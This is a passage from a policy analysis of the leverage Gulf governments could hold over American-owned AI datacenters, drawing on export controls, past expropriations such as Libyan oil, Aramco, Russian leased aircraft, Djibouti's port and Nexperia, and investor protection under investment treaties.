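The order concerned cyber security and applied worldwide, so it did not test leverage over a host. It did show that the government could act without a new law. Export controls had previously covered chips and copies of model weights, and officials had not generally treated foreign use of software on American servers as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) nevertheless considers the legal authority plausible. An order against the UAE alone would be easier to follow, since a company can close the accounts of customers in one country without checking every user's nationality.

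The episode also shows what a government can get from a company by stopping its product. As the controls ended, Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test frontier models before release and set up research teams to work on the government's concerns. Bove notes that the company was preparing to go public and that the risk of another order could have interfered with the offering. Anthropic had a lot to lose from a long shutdown and had seen the government carry one out. But this was Anthropic's own government, which has far more power over an American company than Abu Dhabi does.

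Losing American models would inconvenience a Gulf government, probably only temporarily. Abu Dhabi uses OpenAI's models in its administration and would have to rebuild those services. But the UAE already has K2-Think, a model based on Alibaba's Qwen (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does. Washington can't withdraw the many Chinese models that anyone can download. But these models still need chips, so losing chips would do more lasting damage.

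### Could Chinese chips replace American ones?

If China could supply the chips that the United States withheld, C would fall. In the earlier example, a C of 6 made the host's threat worthless. If Chinese supplies reduced C to 3.5, the payment would be positive again, but only 0.25.

In 2025 China could not have come close to replacing the Nvidia chips the UAE was expecting. Just Security reported that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, made about 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chips in 2024 and would make about 300,000 in 2025, plus 100,000 of the newer 910C. The UAE's reported quota of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year was larger than SMIC's expected 2025 output of both Huawei chips, and Nvidia's chips were better. The first announced deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved 3,000. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argued at the time that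 only the United States could supply high-end chips at scale and should use this to win concessions from the Gulf.

China's position has improved since then. In June 2026 a Chinese developer released a model that was reportedly trained on Chinese-made chips. According to AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, the model may match Mythos on cyber security. This is good evidence that Chinese chips can support advanced training. It is weaker evidence about exports, since one developer can train a strong model with a small fraction of the chips needed to fill a 5 GW campus.

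Chinese companies also need Chinese-made chips. After Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, Beijing discouraged its AI companies from buying it, even though it was better than the domestic chips they could get. Graylin and Rosenwasser explain that Beijing wanted to push demand towards Chinese manufacturers. That policy should help those manufacturers grow, but for now it leaves fewer of their chips for foreign buyers. Chinese leaders might still send some to the Gulf for political reasons. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to another source, a fast-growing grey market in restricted chips.

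Chinese suppliers already do some business with Gulf governments. Lawfare reported that Abu Dhabi's government services platform, TAMM, relied on Tencent's cloud and that Huawei's cloud business was helping the Saudi government build a data platform. A Gulf government that lost American supplies could probably get enough Chinese chips for its ministries, armed forces and police. China is much less likely to be able to supply enough to fill the rest of the Abu Dhabi campus in 2026 or 2027. OpenAI and Microsoft would not move into a building full of Huawei chips, so the host would need new tenants as well as new machines.

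### Retaliation costs the United States too

Washington's threats, like the host's, are open to doubt because carrying them out would hurt the side making them. The UAE can doubt that Washington would damage its own companies and alliances over one datacenter, just as a developer can doubt that the UAE would give up billions of dollars in rent.

The June restriction lasted less than three weeks but still did harm. Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands raised concerns about depending on American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as available across borders. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's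 embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that the restriction undercut the administration's own campaign to sell American AI abroad.

Customers' behaviour is harder to attribute to the order. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Their share had been growing since late 2024, when it was under 2 percent, and low prices are an obvious reason. OpenRouter's users are also more willing to switch models than most companies or governments.

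Woodward and Rogoyski think repeated coercion drives customers away faster, and compare AI to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe then built Galileo despite its alliance with Washington, while Russia revived its own system and China built another. Together they spent tens of billions of dollars to avoid depending on a free service. A chip ban against the UAE would give many other governments a similar reason to pay for alternatives.

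Some forms of retaliation would hurt the United States much less than others. Freezing Emirati investments could frighten other foreign investors and cut off money that OpenAI and xAI want. Reducing military support would expose American bases. Withholding chips would do less damage, because while demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell them to someone else at about the same price. A Gulf government therefore has more reason to believe this threat than the other large American ones.

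OpenAI would pay any rent increase, but the US government would bear the diplomatic consequences of fighting it. If Abu Dhabi asked for an extra $100 million a year, Washington might reasonably decide that the money was not worth a dispute with a wartime partner. OpenAI would then have to choose between paying and moving out. A demand for $5 billion, or for a copy of the model weights, would be much more likely to lead the US government to intervene.

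## What happened when governments seized foreign assets before?

Through several years of negotiation in the 1970s, Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi gained control of oil industries that Western companies had built and still ran. Libya took control of its oil industry by decree, then spent years in disputes with the companies. More recent disputes over aircraft, a port and a chipmaker involve assets that, like a datacenter, need foreign suppliers or customers.

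### Libya's decrees

On November 29 and 30, 1971, Iran occupied three Gulf islands nominally under British protection. According to *International Arbitrations between States and Foreign Private Parties*, Libya nationalised everything BP owned there a week later because Britain had failed to prevent the occupation. BP had no part in the dispute. An American developer could likewise lose a Gulf datacenter over a decision in Washington that it had opposed or knew nothing about.

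BP's main asset in Libya was a half share of Sarir, one of the country's largest oilfields. Libya put a state company in charge of it. BP threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil, but Libya found buyers in the Soviet bloc who could refine it without BP's help.

On September 1, 1973, the fourth anniversary of the coup that brought Muammar Gaddafi to power, Libya took 51 percent of the interests of nine more oil companies. In February 1974, just before a meeting of oil-importing countries in Washington, it took the remaining 49 percent from three of them: the Libyan American Oil Company (Liamco) and subsidiaries of Texaco and Standard Oil of California.

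Mondaq's *Oil & Gas Disputes* explains that Libya's nationalisation laws promised compensation but left the amount to a committee. BP, Liamco, and Texaco with its Californian partner all went to arbitration instead. Libya refused to take part, so a single arbitrator decided each case without hearing its side.

All three arbitrators ruled that Libya owed the companies a remedy, but they disagreed about which one. In October 1973, BP's arbitrator awarded damages but refused to restore the company's concession, its right to produce oil in Libya. In January 1977, Texaco's arbitrator found that restoring its concessions was still possible and ordered Libya to honour the contracts, according to ICCA's *Texaco Overseas Petroleum Company (US) & California Asiatic Oil Company(US) v. Government*. Three months later, Liamco's arbitrator decided that restoration was impossible. According to *LIAMCO v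 Libya*, he awarded "equitable compensation" of about $79.9 million, which covered Liamco's equipment in full but only part of the profits it claimed to have lost.

BP settled in November 1974 for about $40 million in cash. Texaco and its partner settled in September 1977 for $152 million worth of crude oil, delivered over 15 months. Liamco tried for years to enforce its award in American and European courts before settling in the early 1980s.

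Texaco won an arbitration order to restore its contracts in Libya but did not get its oilfields back. The arbitration led to a settlement that got the companies some money, and *Libyan nationalizations* treats this as proof that the process works. But a developer that won a similar order over a datacenter could expect a payment a few years later, by which time its chips would be out of date.

### How Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi bought control

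The American companies Exxon, Mobil, Texaco and Standard Oil of California owned Aramco, which produced nearly all of Saudi Arabia's oil. In 1972 the Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, negotiated an agreement he called "participation", under which the kingdom would buy 25 percent of Aramco's oil operations in 1973 and raise its share to 51 percent in the early 1980s.

The schedule did not last. Oil prices roughly quadrupled between October 1973 and January 1974, and Saudi Arabia raised its share to 60 percent in 1974 and completed the purchase in 1980. It paid book value for the company's equipment, which is roughly its original cost less depreciation. That price excluded most of the value of the right to sell Saudi oil.

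Saudi Arabia took ownership without losing the engineers, refineries or customers, because the Americans stayed on. Under terms agreed in the mid-1970s, they were to provide technical services for about 21 cents a barrel, when a barrel sold for about $12, and to market most of the oil.

This was much friendlier than Libya's approach, but the companies had little choice. Algeria had taken majority control of French oil companies in 1971 and Iraq had nationalised its largest foreign producer in 1972, so Aramco's owners could see what might happen if they refused to sell. Within eight years Saudi Arabia had acquired all of Aramco, the richest oil operation in the world, so the peaceful outcome doesn't show that custody gave the country little leverage.

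Abu Dhabi bought 25 percent of its main producers in 1973, raised its share to 60 percent in 1974, and stopped there. BP, Shell, the French company now called TotalEnergies, and several others kept 40 percent of the main onshore concession until it expired in January 2014, 75 years after an earlier ruler signed it. The emirate then sold new 40-year stakes to foreign partners, including TotalEnergies and BP.

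Abu Dhabi's record deserves more weight than Libya's because OpenAI's datacenter is being built in that emirate. Abu Dhabi kept its foreign partners through several oil booms, when it could have earned more in the short run by taking their shares. But it also more than doubled its own stake in two years as soon as market conditions allowed. A developer that relied on the emirate's past restraint and overlooked this increase would be unprepared for the renewal of its lease.

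### How often governments expropriated

Decker and Bucheli identify three periods in which several governments took over foreign investors' assets. One was the 1920s and 1930s, when revolutionary governments expelled foreign companies, especially in energy. The largest was the 1960s and 1970s, when takeovers occurred in Latin America and the newly independent countries of Africa and Asia.

The political scientist Stephen Kobrin made the standard count of that wave. He counted all the firms a government took in one industry in one year as a single act. He found 511 acts in 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976, affecting 1,535 firms. The annual number peaked at 83 in 1975 and fell to single figures in the early 1980s. The value of the seized property is much less certain. GAO's *Nationalizations and Expropriations of U.S. Direct Private Foreign Investment*, a 1977 study by Congress's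 auditors, found it virtually impossible to get complete figures even for American companies.

Kobrin estimated that governments had taken fewer than 5 percent of the foreign-owned firms in developing countries. Spread over 17 years, 5 percent is about 0.3 percent a year, or 3.5 percent over the twelve years in Carnegie's datacenter model. At that level of risk, an owner would still have gained from building in the UAE before the war, because it would take about a 10 percent chance of losing everything to cancel the gain.

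But the average is misleading because some industries were far more exposed than others. Natural resources, infrastructure, and banking and insurance accounted for about 64 percent of forced sales and seizures between 1922 and 2006. Most of the large oil-exporting countries took over at least a majority share of their oil industries. A datacenter is fixed, expensive and politically visible infrastructure, so it probably faces a higher risk of seizure than a shoe factory does.

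Kobrin expected the decline to continue. By the late 1970s many governments had taken the mines and oilfields they most wanted. They had also become better at taxing and regulating foreign companies, so they had less need to own them. *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992* (Minor, 1994) extended the count to 1992 and found that the decline had continued. By then many developing countries were selling state companies to private investors.

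The forecast that expropriation would stay rare has been only partly right. Seizures have increased since the mid-1990s, though they remain less common than in the 1970s, and they tend to rise and fall with mineral prices. Computing power is expensive now, and a host would gain more from seizing a datacenter when it is expensive than during a glut.

These counts also leave out most of the milder measures a host could use. If a government learns to collect the same money through an electricity surcharge, expropriations fall but the foreign company is no better off. Kobrin's explanation for the decline implies that governments often made this kind of switch.

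### The aircraft that stayed in Russia

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, foreign companies owned about half of Russia's civilian aircraft and leased them to Russian airlines. Fortune (2022) counted about 515 leased aircraft, worth about $10 billion. The European Union ordered the leasing companies to cancel their contracts by the end of March. On March 10 Russia banned the export of aircraft. It then kept most of the leased aircraft and put them on its own register.

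Western governments had also stopped the supply of parts, and Airbus and Boeing had withdrawn their support, so Russia had little left to lose with its suppliers by keeping the aircraft. As long as the Gulf states expect more chips, they have much to lose with their suppliers by seizing datacenters.

In June 2025, more than three years later, most of the aircraft at issue in a large London lawsuit were still carrying passengers in Russia, as the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2025) noted. The aircraft were supposed to stop flying within months, according to BlackSeaNews' *Russia's Circumvention of Sanctions to Sustain Civil Aviation in 2025*.

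Russian airlines bought Western aircraft parts through other countries. Reuters used customs data to count $1.2 billion worth between May 2022 and June 2023, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Russian airlines continue to import Western spare parts for aircraft maintenance*. That figure includes only shipments made directly to airlines and their maintenance units, so the real total was probably higher. The suppliers were in China, Turkey, Central Asia, Moldova and the UAE, which means UAE companies have already sold parts that kept aircraft seized by another country flying.

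The airlines have become less reliable as a result. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Ural Airlines to Extend Airbus A320 Lifespan Amid Parts Shortages* (2026) reports that about 800 technical faults disrupted flights in 2025, four times as many as the year before. In September 2025, Russia asked the UN's aviation agency to help ease the restrictions on parts for more than 700 Boeing and Airbus aircraft. Its own manufacturers delivered only one of the 15 airliners planned for the year. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Russia's aviation industry has no replacement for Western aircraft* adds that airlines have dismantled some aircraft for spares and will have to retire about 109 foreign ones. Ukraine has an interest in making the situation look bad, but Russia's own request to ease the restrictions also suggests that parts are scarce.

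A host with a seized datacenter could use the same methods, and safety would constrain it less than it does an airline. A failed server mostly inconveniences its users rather than putting passengers' lives at risk, so the host could run damaged machines until they stopped.

### Who paid for the aircraft

Russia eventually bought many of the planes. Since 2023 its airlines have reached settlements in which the foreign owner gives up its claim and a Russian state company takes ownership. According to Interfax's *Урегулирование по шести оставшимся у "Аэрофлота" иностранным самолетам оценили в $100 млн* (2026), the government set aside nearly 297 billion roubles in 2023 to settle claims on 162 aircraft. At that year's average exchange rate, this was about $3.5 billion, or a little over $20 million per aircraft. In June 2026 Aeroflot, Russia's largest airline, still had six aircraft to settle,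 for about $100 million.

The airlines wanted to fly abroad, where a court could order the arrest of a disputed aircraft as soon as it landed. Aeroflot had cancelled international flights in 2022 because of this risk, which a settlement removes. A foreign court could not do the same to a datacenter in Abu Dhabi, so its owner would lack the pressure that helped the leasing companies get paid. The owner might still sue foreign customers who knowingly used the seized machines, as BP threatened to do with buyers of its oil.

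Insurers paid much of the rest. In *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims*, six groups of owners sued their insurers over 147 aircraft and 16 spare engines insured for more than $4.5 billion. The owners had one kind of cover for losses from war and government action, and another for losses from almost anything else. The insurers disagreed about whether the airlines had kept the aircraft for commercial reasons or because the government made them. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025), the judge ruled on June 11, 2025 that the owners lost their aircraft when the export ban took effect, so the war insurers had to pay.

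A datacenter owner could face a much harder version of that argument. If G42 stopped repairing the cooling system, or the state utility cited a shortage, an insurer could call it a commercial dispute and say the policy covered only acts of government. The aircraft owners could point to Russia's published export ban as an official cause with a date, but a careful host would not publish such an order.

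AerCap, the largest aircraft leasing company, won just over $1 billion of the roughly $2 billion it had sought in that case (Insurance Journal, 2026). In 2022 it had taken a $2.7 billion charge for the loss (Law Society of Ireland, *AerCap's $1 billion award in insurance case*, 2025). By February 2026 it had collected $3.0 billion from all sources, more than the original charge (Intelligent Insurer, *AerCap more than recovered its aviation loss*, 2026). About half of that arrived in 2025 (Aviation News Online, *AerCap reports full year 2025 results*), so the company waited three years for much of its money.

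In March 2026 the Court of Appeal let three of the war insurers challenge the judgment, partly on whether the owners had suffered a "total loss", according to 7KBW's *War risks insurers permission to appeal in AerCap Ireland Ltd v AIG*. That question would matter for a datacenter that a host had switched off but not damaged. In May another judge rejected Chubb and Fidelis's attempt to recover about $340 million, most of which they had paid to AerCap (Corry (2026), in *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London*). In another London trial, which began in October, owners are claiming under policies that the Russian airlines had arranged. Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers* reports that the reinsurers think Russian law forbids such claims.

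### Djibouti and the Emirati port company

DP World, a port operator owned by the government of Dubai, won a concession in 2006 to build and run a container terminal in Djibouti, near the mouth of the Red Sea. Djibouti's government later decided that the contract unfairly favoured DP World and tried to renegotiate. On February 23, 2018, it seized the terminal. It also made DP World's employees leave the country, according to Garowe Online's *DP World Wins Court Ruling Over Djibouti Port Terminal Seizure*.

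Djibouti could run the terminal without DP World. The cranes and dockworkers were already there, and most of the cargo was going to or from Ethiopia, which has no coast and few other routes to the sea, so customers had to keep using the terminal. Customers depend far less on a Gulf datacenter, since most could send their work to Frankfurt or Texas if those sites had room.

DP World went to arbitration in London and won repeatedly. In August 2018 the arbitrators ruled that the concession "remains valid and binding". The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs publicised the decision in *London Court of International Arbitration Finds Djiboutian Government's seizure of Doraleh Terminal* (2018), so the Emirati government is on record as welcoming a ruling that a host cannot escape an investor's contract by passing a new law. If Abu Dhabi ever took over an American datacenter, the owner's lawyers would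 quote it.

DP World has won awards against Djibouti's government but has not recovered its terminal or, by its own account, collected the money. In July 2024 a US district court confirmed an award of $200 million, according to Dubai Media Office's *US court enforces $200m award against Government of Djibouti*. Djibouti had not opposed the request for confirmation. By autumn 2025 the awards against the government totaled about $685 million.

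DP World had brought a separate case against Djibouti's port company, its partner in the terminal. According to Dubai Media Office's *Arbitration tribunal rejects Djibouti port company bid to escape contract*, the state owned most of the company and China Merchants, a Hong Kong-based port operator, owned 23.5 percent. In September 2025 the arbitrators confirmed that the seizure was unlawful but awarded no damages, because the government, not the port company, had done the harm. Dubai Media Office's *London Court confirms Djibouti acted illegally in seizing DP World-built terminal* stresses that claims worth about $1 billion remain open against the government and China Merchants. Djibouti's government said the case had been dismissed and the matter was closed, according to Maritime Review's *Djibouti dispute will continue despite ruling*.

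OpenAI could face the same difficulty if its contract is with G42. If the Emirati government cut the power, G42 might tell an arbitrator that it had wanted to supply the machines. OpenAI would then need a separate basis for a claim against the state.

### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia, a chipmaker headquartered in the Netherlands with factories in Europe and Asia, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Wingtech, a Chinese company, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion). The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in December 2024, and extended the restrictions to subsidiaries like Nexperia in September 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025).

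On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister invoked a law that no government had used since 1952 to intervene in the chipmaker Nexperia. The law let him block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or Europe's chip supply (Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025)). He accused Nexperia's Chinese chief executive of improperly moving money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. Separately, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive at the request of other board members and put nearly all the shares held by Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, under an administrator. Wingtech remained the owner on paper but could no longer use its votes, and it received no compensation.

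China responded within days, blocking exports of Nexperia's finished products from its territory on October 4, according to Just Auto's *Dutch government lifts controls on Nexperia*. About 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments had come from a single plant in Dongguan, in southern China, and carmakers around the world soon ran short of chips. On November 19, seven weeks after issuing the order, the Dutch minister suspended it. He called the suspension a constructive step after talks with China and said he saw China's measures to restore supply as "a show of goodwill" (Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025)).

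Of these disputes, this one is closest to the threat that worries people about Gulf datacenters. China got a concession by stopping output from the Dongguan plant, which was on Chinese territory and supplied foreign companies that depended on it. China did not need to own or seize the plant. Other things helped, including a wider trade deal between China and the United States. But the Dutch suspended the order only after China had begun to ease the pressure, and they never said that their worries about the company had gone away.

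China had leverage because so much of Nexperia's output shipped from Dongguan. If Dongguan had handled only 7 percent of the company's shipments, customers could have waited or bought from a competitor. The Gulf's share of the world's AI compute is still small, and an American developer with most of its machines at home does not yet depend on the Gulf as Nexperia depended on Dongguan.

The Dutch concession did not reunite the company, because the court's measures stayed in force. Nexperia split into one group of factories under the Dutch headquarters and another under its Chinese managers. The European factories stopped sending silicon wafers to the Dongguan plant, which had made them into finished chips, and the plant stopped serving the Dutch side. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* reports that the Chinese side found local wafer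 makers, began early production with them in the summer of 2026, and expected a fully domestic supply for its three main product lines by the end of the year. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

So within a little over a year, each side had replaced much of what the other had withheld. By using its control of the factory once, China gave foreign customers a strong reason not to depend on it again. A Gulf host could not replace withheld AI chips, which are far harder to make than Nexperia's. But a developer could replace the host, as Nexperia is replacing Dongguan, by building its next sites elsewhere.

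Both companies have suffered severe financial harm. Nexperia removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts and recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025, equal to more than half its annual revenue (Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units*, 2026). Wingtech's revenue fell by 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026, and its shares lost more than 70 percent of their value in the year to mid-November (Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*).

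Dutch and Chinese courts now contradict each other. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into how Nexperia had been run (Evertiq, *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance*, 2026). In May Wingtech sued in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan and the return of its control of Nexperia, and in August the Dongguan court froze 2.1 billion yuan in assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister unit. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three others, whom it accuses of building a rival supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech may also bring a claim under an investment treaty, according to a report in Chinese state media (Global Times, *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia*, 2026).

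On November 11, 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to drop parts of its Chinese lawsuit and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million. The officials running Nexperia may now look for investors to take a majority or minority stake. They deny planning to expropriate Wingtech, but Wingtech says they proposed leaving it the Chinese companies and a minority stake in everything else (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). Wingtech plans to appeal. The Dutch government presented its original measure as limited and temporary, but fourteen months later Wingtech still has no control of Nexperia, and the company is split in two.

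### Oilfields, aircraft and datacenters

The table compares the assets by what would matter to a government thinking of taking one. The entries are rough judgements.

| Asset | Useful life | What the host needs from abroad | Who can use the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oilfield | Decades | Equipment and specialists, from many suppliers | Almost any refinery |
| Airliner | 20 to 30 years | Parts and technical support, mainly from two manufacturers and their suppliers | Passengers, mostly on domestic routes while ownership is in dispute |
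| Port terminal | Decades | Crane parts, and ships that want to call there | Traders in the surrounding region |
| AI datacenter | Decades for the building, perhaps four to six years for the chips | Chips, parts and software, mostly from a few American companies | Anyone with a network connection who trusts the operator |

Delay reduces the value of a datacenter far more than that of an oilfield. If a dispute stops an oilfield for a year, the oil is still in the ground and the owner can sell it later. Suppose a chip lasts four years and its rental price falls by 30 percent a year. If it earns $1 in its first year, it earns $1 + $0.70 + $0.49 + $0.34, or about $2.53, over its life. A host that needs the first year to get seized chips working loses about 40 percent of that total. After three idle years, about as long as BP waited for its settlement, only 14 percent is left.

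The chips are worth little to a host that cannot start them quickly, but the owner also has less time to wait for a court. A host that wanted a better deal could therefore gain from delay alone.

The foreign airliners Russia seized have kept flying, and seized chips could also run for years. But an airliner from 2015 carries as many passengers as it did when new, and travellers inside Russia have few alternatives, whereas customers paying for computing could choose newer chips.

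The seizures by Libya, Djibouti and Russia are reasons to expect a host country to seize foreign datacenters, but each of those governments had reason to think it could do without the foreign company. Libya could sell its oil to the Soviet bloc, Djibouti had Ethiopia's trade, and Russia had already lost its Western suppliers. The UAE in late 2026 is not in a similar position, because it still needs American chips and foreign tenants.

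That makes the purchase of Aramco and Abu Dhabi's 60 percent stake better guides to what the Gulf governments would do. Both governments wanted the foreign companies to stay, and asked for more as their own bargaining position improved. The UAE might start by asking for higher rent or a share of the machines for Emirati use, and would probably ask when compute was scarce. The main difference is that Saudi Arabia could wait years for a better moment, because oil does not age as chips do.

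If the United States permanently banned chip deliveries, Russia would be the better precedent, because the UAE would have foreign machines it could not replace and traders who know how to find parts.

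## What does the law protect?

If Bahrain seized an American company's datacenter, the company could take Bahrain's government to international arbitration under a treaty. The United States has no such treaty with the UAE or Saudi Arabia, where American companies plan their largest Gulf sites. There, a company would need a contract that allowed arbitration or an investment made through a third country that has a treaty with the host country.

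### How companies gained the right to sue governments

Governments argued for decades about what they owed foreigners whose property they took. In 1938, US Secretary of State Cordell Hull insisted that Mexico make "prompt, adequate and effective" payment for farmland it had taken from Americans. Mexico replied that foreigners were entitled only to what its own citizens got.

After 1945 many newly independent states sided with Mexico. A 1962 UN resolution called for "appropriate" compensation, a word vague enough for both sides to accept. In 1974 developing countries used their majority at the UN to adopt a charter that left compensation to the law and courts of the state that had taken the property.

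Meanwhile, capital-exporting countries were negotiating better terms with individual governments. West Germany and Pakistan signed the first bilateral investment treaty (BIT) in 1959. Some governments that opposed Hull's rule at the UN later accepted it in BITs, probably because they were competing for the same foreign investors.

A right to compensation was of limited use if a company could claim it only in the host's courts or through its home government. A convention drawn up at the World Bank in 1965 created the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), where a company can bring a case directly against a state if the state has consented. Most bilateral investment treaties of the 1960s and 1970s allowed such claims only over expropriation, according to *The Law, Policy and Practice of a Major Petroleum Exporting Country* (Alshahrani and Subedi, 2022). Most treaties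 since the 1990s have allowed claims over any breach. The law firm Quinn Emanuel counts at least 2,608 investment agreements in force.

### What the US–Bahrain treaty requires

The United States and Bahrain signed a typical bilateral investment treaty in 1999. Enforcement and Compliance's *Bahrain Bilateral Investment Treaty* (2000) contains the text and the State Department's explanation of it. Under the treaty, Bahrain may expropriate an American investment only for a public purpose, without discrimination, with due process, and with prompt, adequate and effective compensation, a standard known as the Hull formula.

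In a direct expropriation, the government takes the property itself. In an indirect one, the company keeps its title but government measures destroy most of the property's value. The State Department also describes "creeping" expropriation, in which a series of measures adds up to a taking. According to Quinn Emanuel, arbitrators found an indirect expropriation in Peru, where protests led the government to revoke the decree that a Canadian company needed for its silver mine.

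Compensation has to equal the property's market value just before the taking, plus interest. This rule suits the owner of AI chips, because the host would owe what a chip was worth on the day of the seizure, even though it might be almost worthless by the time arbitrators decide the case.

The treaty has other rules that bear on the measures a host might use against a datacenter. The table gives a rough judgement of how strong a claim would be if the host did not plead national security.

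| What the host does | Relevant rule | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Seizes the building and chips | Direct expropriation | Strong |
| Revokes a permit or cuts the power | Indirect expropriation | Strong if the site loses nearly all its value, weak for a short outage |
| Demands the company's technology as a condition of operating | Ban on forced technology transfer | Strong, unless the technology is the price of a subsidy or other advantage |
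| Has a state utility charge American sites more than local ones | Equal treatment, which also binds state companies | Fairly strong |
| Adds a surcharge for every large datacenter | Fair and equitable treatment, which limits arbitrary conduct and broken promises | Weak, unless the host had promised a fixed price |
| Excludes foreign staff | Entry for investors' staff, subject to immigration law | Weak |
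| Raises taxes | Expropriation only | Very weak |

A company that considers a tax expropriatory must first ask the tax authorities of both countries whether it is. If they agree within nine months that it isn't, the company cannot take the claim to arbitration. For most other disputes, the company can start arbitration 90 days after the dispute arises. Bahrain has already consented to arbitration in the treaty, so it can't block a case by refusing to take part. It also can't deduct the company's insurance payout from what it owes.

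### Which Gulf states have a treaty with the United States?

The UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, keeps a database of investment treaties. Its entry for the US, *United States of America*, lists a bilateral investment treaty with Bahrain, in force since May 2001, and a free trade agreement with Oman, in force since 2009, that includes an investment chapter. It lists no bilateral investment treaty with the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar.

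The UAE and the United States signed a framework agreement on trade and investment in 2004, but UNCTAD lists it as not in force. Leeds Beckett University's *Investor Compensation for Amazon Data Centre Strikes in the Iran War* explains that the agreement contains no substantive protection for investors, so it would not help them much even if it were in force. Saudi Arabia's 2003 framework agreement is in force, but the Gulf Research Center describes it as a platform for dialogue. UNCTAD's *Saudi Arabia* shows that the kingdom has no BIT with the United States, although it has them with more than twenty other countries.

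An American company not covered by a treaty still has some protection. It can negotiate a contract that sends disputes to arbitration, as DP World did in Djibouti. But Alshahrani and Subedi point out that a Saudi government body generally needs the prime minister's approval before it can agree to arbitrate. The company can also ask the US government to take up its case under general international law. The government can refuse, and might well do so while the host is a wartime partner.

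### Investing through a third country

Many BITs protect any company incorporated in the partner country, even if its owners are from elsewhere. An American developer could therefore own its Gulf site through a Singapore subsidiary and bring a claim under Singapore's treaty with the host country. The choice of country matters, as the table shows. The UAE column comes from UNCTAD's *United Arab Emirates* as it stood in July 2026.

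| Subsidiary's country | BIT with the UAE | BIT with Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | In force since 1999 | In force since 2008 |
| Belgium or Luxembourg | In force since 2007 | In force since 2004 |
| Singapore | In force since 2012 | In force since 2007 |
| Japan | In force since 2020 | In force since 2017 |
| United Kingdom | In force since 1993 | None |
| Mauritius | In force since 2017 | None |
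| Netherlands | Signed in 2013, not in force | None |
| Ireland | None | None |

Several American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so a company that simply used its existing Irish subsidiary would gain nothing in either country.

This route is common. The OECD's *Modernising the UAE's investment treaties* estimates that treaties cover about 80 percent of the foreign direct investment in the UAE. Most of the covered investment comes through Switzerland, Belgium, Luxembourg and Mauritius. The UAE can't withdraw this protection quickly, because many of its treaties continue to protect existing investments for 15 to 20 years after a government ends them.

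Saudi Arabia's treaties may be less dependable. Alshahrani and Subedi argue that most of them mention arbitration without firmly committing the kingdom to it, so a company would need Saudi consent again once a dispute began. Their examples include the treaties with Singapore and with Belgium and Luxembourg. They acknowledge that other scholars think a government could not refuse consent without good reason. The wording has not stopped investors from bringing seven cases against the kingdom in about four years.

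Saudi Arabia notified ICSID in 1980 that it might not submit disputes over oil or "acts of sovereignty" to it. Seizing a datacenter on security grounds could count as an act of sovereignty. But Alshahrani and Subedi explain that the notice has no direct legal effect by itself, and it doesn't apply to arbitration outside ICSID.

The company must make these arrangements before it can foresee a dispute. If it moves a site into a Swiss subsidiary after that, arbitrators may dismiss its claim as an abuse of the system. Philip Morris lost a case against Australia because it had put its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary after the government announced a plan to ban logos on cigarette packets.

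A dispute probably becomes foreseeable if the host writes to ask for a share of the chips, but general worries about Gulf datacenters probably aren't enough. OpenAI had not signed its Stargate UAE lease as of September 2026, so it may still be able to choose which subsidiary signs. Making that choice after the first serious argument with Abu Dhabi would give it much less legal protection.

A subsidiary that exists only on paper may not qualify for treaty protection. The US–Bahrain treaty, for example, lets either government deny protection to a company owned by outsiders if it does no substantial business in the country where it is registered. Control also matters. Arbitrators rejected a French fashion and restaurant group's claim against Saudi Arabia over the closure of its shops because the group did not sufficiently control the business, according to Al Tamimi's *Makae Europe SARL v Kingdom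 of Saudi Arabia*.

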